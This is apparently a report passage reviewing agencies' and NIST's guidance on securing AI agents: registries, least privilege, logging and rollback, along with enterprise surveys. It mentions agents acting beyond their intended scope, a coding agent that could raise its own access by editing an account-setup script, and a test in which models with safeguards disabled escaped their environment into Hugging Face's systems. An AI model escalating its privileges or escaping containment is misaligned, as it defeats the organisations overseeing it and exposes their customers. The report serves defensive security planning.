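The agencies want each organisation to keep a trusted registry that ties every agent's identity to an authorised role. The organisation should refuse access to any agent or key missing from the registry, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. This comparison can reveal agents that employees set up in secret, or entries for agents that nobody uses any more. The organisation should cancel the unused agents' credentials.

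They do not require the registry to name an owner, but they say elsewhere that an organisation's policies should define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, goes further and wants a human owner for every agent who approves what it can do and which systems it can touch. It makes sense to keep both in one place. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

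```
Agent:        invoice agent, version 3
Owner:        head of finance
Role:         read overdue invoices, draft a summary
Tools:        search_invoices, read_invoice
Email:        none, the employee sends the summary
Next review:  1 March 2027
```

The agencies recommend widening access in stages, so this agent cannot send email yet. The company could first test the agent on made-up invoices, then let it read real ones and draft summaries, and later let it email the auditor with the employee's approval. If the agent performed badly, the company would move it back a stage.

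The agencies do not say how much good performance justifies the next stage. For ordinary mistakes, if an agent completes n independent tasks without an error, the company can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 100 summaries without an error, the agent could still have an error rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 error-free runs, which would take more than eight years for a job that runs once a day. Even that would provide little evidence about attacks, because an attacker chooses inputs that the agent has not handled before.

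Once an agent is running, a central policy decision point should check its identity and authorization at every request. The support-agent scenario shows why, because that agent kept using decisions made at start-up, the kind of remembered check that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The drawback is that every agent then depends on one component. If it fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked. The agencies' advice to use fail-safe defaults supports stopping the agents.

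Agents should also be unable to change their own privileges, and any privileges they delegate should have an expiry time and a recorded history. The first requirement can be hard to guarantee. A coding agent may be unable to edit its own entry in the registry but able to edit the script that sets up new accounts, which it could use to create an account with more access. The company therefore has to examine the agent's authority, meaning everything it can bring about directly or indirectly, as well as its list of permissions.

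For the same reason, the agencies say that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should review any request to delete them. The software around the agent, or the gateway it connects through, has to write the logs. The agencies want the logs to cover prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning and actions. They concede that such logs become very large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. The logs would also contain much of the confidential data the agent had read, so the company would have to restrict access to them too.

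Finally, the agencies recommend regular audits of changes to privileges, outside reviews of systems with high privileges, and a way to return an agent to an earlier version that worked. Returning to an earlier version does not undo what the agent has already done. Even if PocketOS had gone back to an older agent within seconds, it would still have needed backups of its database.

The agencies list more than 100 practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, without ranking them or estimating their cost. A small company could not adopt them all, and some are weaker than others. For example, the agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake. If a planted comment fooled each of three agents 10% of the time, it would fool all three 0.1% of the time if their mistakes were independent.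 If the agents were copies of the same model, the figure could be close to 10%. Narrow permissions and checks at each request do not have this weakness, so a company with little time should start with them.

### What NIST has published

The agencies tell organisations to apply least privilege to agents, but mostly leave others to work out how. NIST has taken on part of that work. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

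The February paper consists mostly of questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Another is how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. The project would cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources, so it would not at first help a company whose invoice agent deals with a supplier's agent.

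Besides the token standards, Booth and colleagues are considering two other standards that suit the agencies' registry and role checks. System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) automatically creates, updates and removes identities across many systems. A company that retired its invoice agent could use it to remove all the agent's accounts at once. Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources, attributes and policies as one graph, and can update a policy when an event occurs.

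*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent fails. They asked for durable logs, auditable delegation and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). In a talk on 10 November, Galluzzo still described the project as planned. By then NIST had published two blog posts, one in August on practices to avoid and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

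NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls, with guidance, that NIST has tailored to a particular use. NIST plans five, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* shows its progress as of 20 October. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", not because the overlays now cover only more powerful systems.

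Other NIST work has moved faster. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their effects. NIST also worked with two other US agencies, NSA and CISA, to write *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

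| NIST's work | Latest stage |
|---|---|
| Project on agents' identity and authorization | concept paper, February 2026; practice guide planned |
| Overlays for single and multiple agents | planned |
| Overlay for predictive AI | annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | final, September 2026 |
| Practices for incidents in training and testing | published October 2026 |
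| Classification of attacks on agents | draft, November 2026; comments until 18 December |

NIST has not yet finished a guide to limiting agents' access. The six agencies' guidance is advisory, and the incident practices are explicitly voluntary.

Some industries have binding rules, but these mainly concern who is responsible for what AI does. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) that Britain's rules for senior managers in finance and Australia's financial regulator both expect a named person to be accountable. As he describes them, these rules do not limit what an agent may reach. He also says that the vendor is "never the answer" when an agent does damage. That is too confident, because Australian law had not settled who was liable for the lost place on the gym's waiting list.

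### What organisations report

Zorz's article mainly covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of those surveyed, 70% reported leaving decisions and actions to AI that "would have required human approval a year ago". Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio published the survey, and the respondents came from ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another, so it gains if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

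The first result shows that many companies are delegating more to agents, but not how much they have delegated. A company would count towards the 70% if it stopped approving its agent's calendar invitations or if it let an agent pay suppliers, and in either case it might still require approval for other actions. People therefore overstate the result when they shorten it, as they often do, to "70% let agents act without human sign-off".

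In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data. That figure is less informative than the 49% who could audit every action, because "visibility" is a vaguer term. At least 35% of respondents therefore believed they had visibility but could not audit every action, and they would struggle to investigate a case like the procurement agent's.

Respondents also named their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter, although most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Respondents could choose only two controls, so those who didn't choose this one may also set such limits. Guardrails built into the AI ranked near the top, but some of those are only instructions that a model can fail to follow.

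VentureBeat's *Agentic security* is the closest to an independent comparison, because it comes from a news outlet rather than a security vendor. It reports that about two-thirds of enterprises enforce limited permissions while agents run, but only about a fifth isolate their riskiest agents. Credentials are shared in nearly two-thirds of agent fleets. The first figure is more encouraging than Illumio's survey, but limited permissions can still be far too broad.

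Another survey shows that organisations' confidence in their access controls is weak evidence that the controls work. Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% are confident that their agents have no more access than they need, but only 33% have done the work to ensure it. In the same survey, 65% had seen an agent go beyond its intended scope, according to Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). If all the respondents answered both questions, at least 59% were confident despite having seen this happen. Some may have fixed the problem since, but probably not nearly all of them.

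Few organisations seem to have a nearly complete registry of agents and their owners. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that only 15% of organisations could name an owner for more than three quarters of their agents. The most common answer was that they could do so for between 26% and 50%. It also found that 54% of organisations had between one and 100 unapproved agents.

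The surveys disagree most about how often things go wrong:

| Survey | Organisations affected | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 47% | a security incident involving an agent |
| Cequence | 65% | an agent acting beyond its intended scope |
| Illumio | 76% | an AI-related security issue or warning sign |
| Rubrik | 98% | a disruptive incident related to an agent |

The last figure comes from a study of more than 800 business decision-makers, according to a press release from AAP. Economist Enterprise carried out the study with support from Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, and the release argues that failure is inevitable. The four figures probably differ more because of their definitions than because of the companies. For example, a warning sign may be an attempt that the controls blocked, which would be a success for access control.

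All four surveys found that agents often do things their owners did not intend, and that many owners cannot trace those actions afterwards. None of them measured how much harm resulted. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own. Dissatisfaction with controls is evidently widespread, though one would expect it from people whose job is to look for problems with those controls.

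### Is the agencies' caution realistic?

Many companies already use agents for more than low-risk tasks. In Illumio's survey, roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work. If an agency tells these companies to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks, they would have to withdraw agents they have come to rely on.

Governments do not follow the strict version either. Booth and colleagues propose several uses for NIST's project, including an agent that analyses security data, which they say carries a higher risk because the data is sensitive. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) issued guidance to government bodies on agents. Its examples include gathering data for compliance reviews and for staff who approve applications for services. Both could easily involve private information, although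 the DTA also wants authorised staff to be able to watch an agent in real time and stop it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) itself took a softer position in July. It was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, had escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. It still encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Both positions were already in the May guidance, where the introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks and the conclusion advises organisations to begin with such tasks.

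Companies give several reasons for moving faster. In the Rubrik study, 90% of decision-makers said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate them, and the release attributes this to competitive pressure. Security chiefs also fear that tight limits will make agents useless, as Townsend describes in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (2026). Nandakumara says that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. Companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but according to Nandakumara they rarely do.

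An agent's job is hard to define in advance, but that is a better reason to start with narrow access than with broad access. As Saltzer and Schroeder argued for fail-safe defaults, users soon report a missing permission, but an excessive one can go unnoticed. A company that starts with narrow access therefore learns from ordinary use what the agent needs, instead of having to search for permissions to remove. However, employees lose some time in the first weeks, and the company may lose a customer because the agent has too little access.

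A ban on all sensitive work is stricter than necessary. The agencies also recommend classifying an agent's actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is more useful than classifying whole tasks. The invoice task is sensitive, but an agent that can read only the 40 overdue invoices and cannot send anything is much safer than one with access to the employee's whole account. The company could allow the restricted agent while still refusing the other.

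Competitive pressure explains why companies hurry, but some of the risk falls on people who gain nothing from it. A company that gives an agent too much access to its own test data bears most of the loss itself, whereas the customers named in 12,000 invoices had no say in how much access the agent got.
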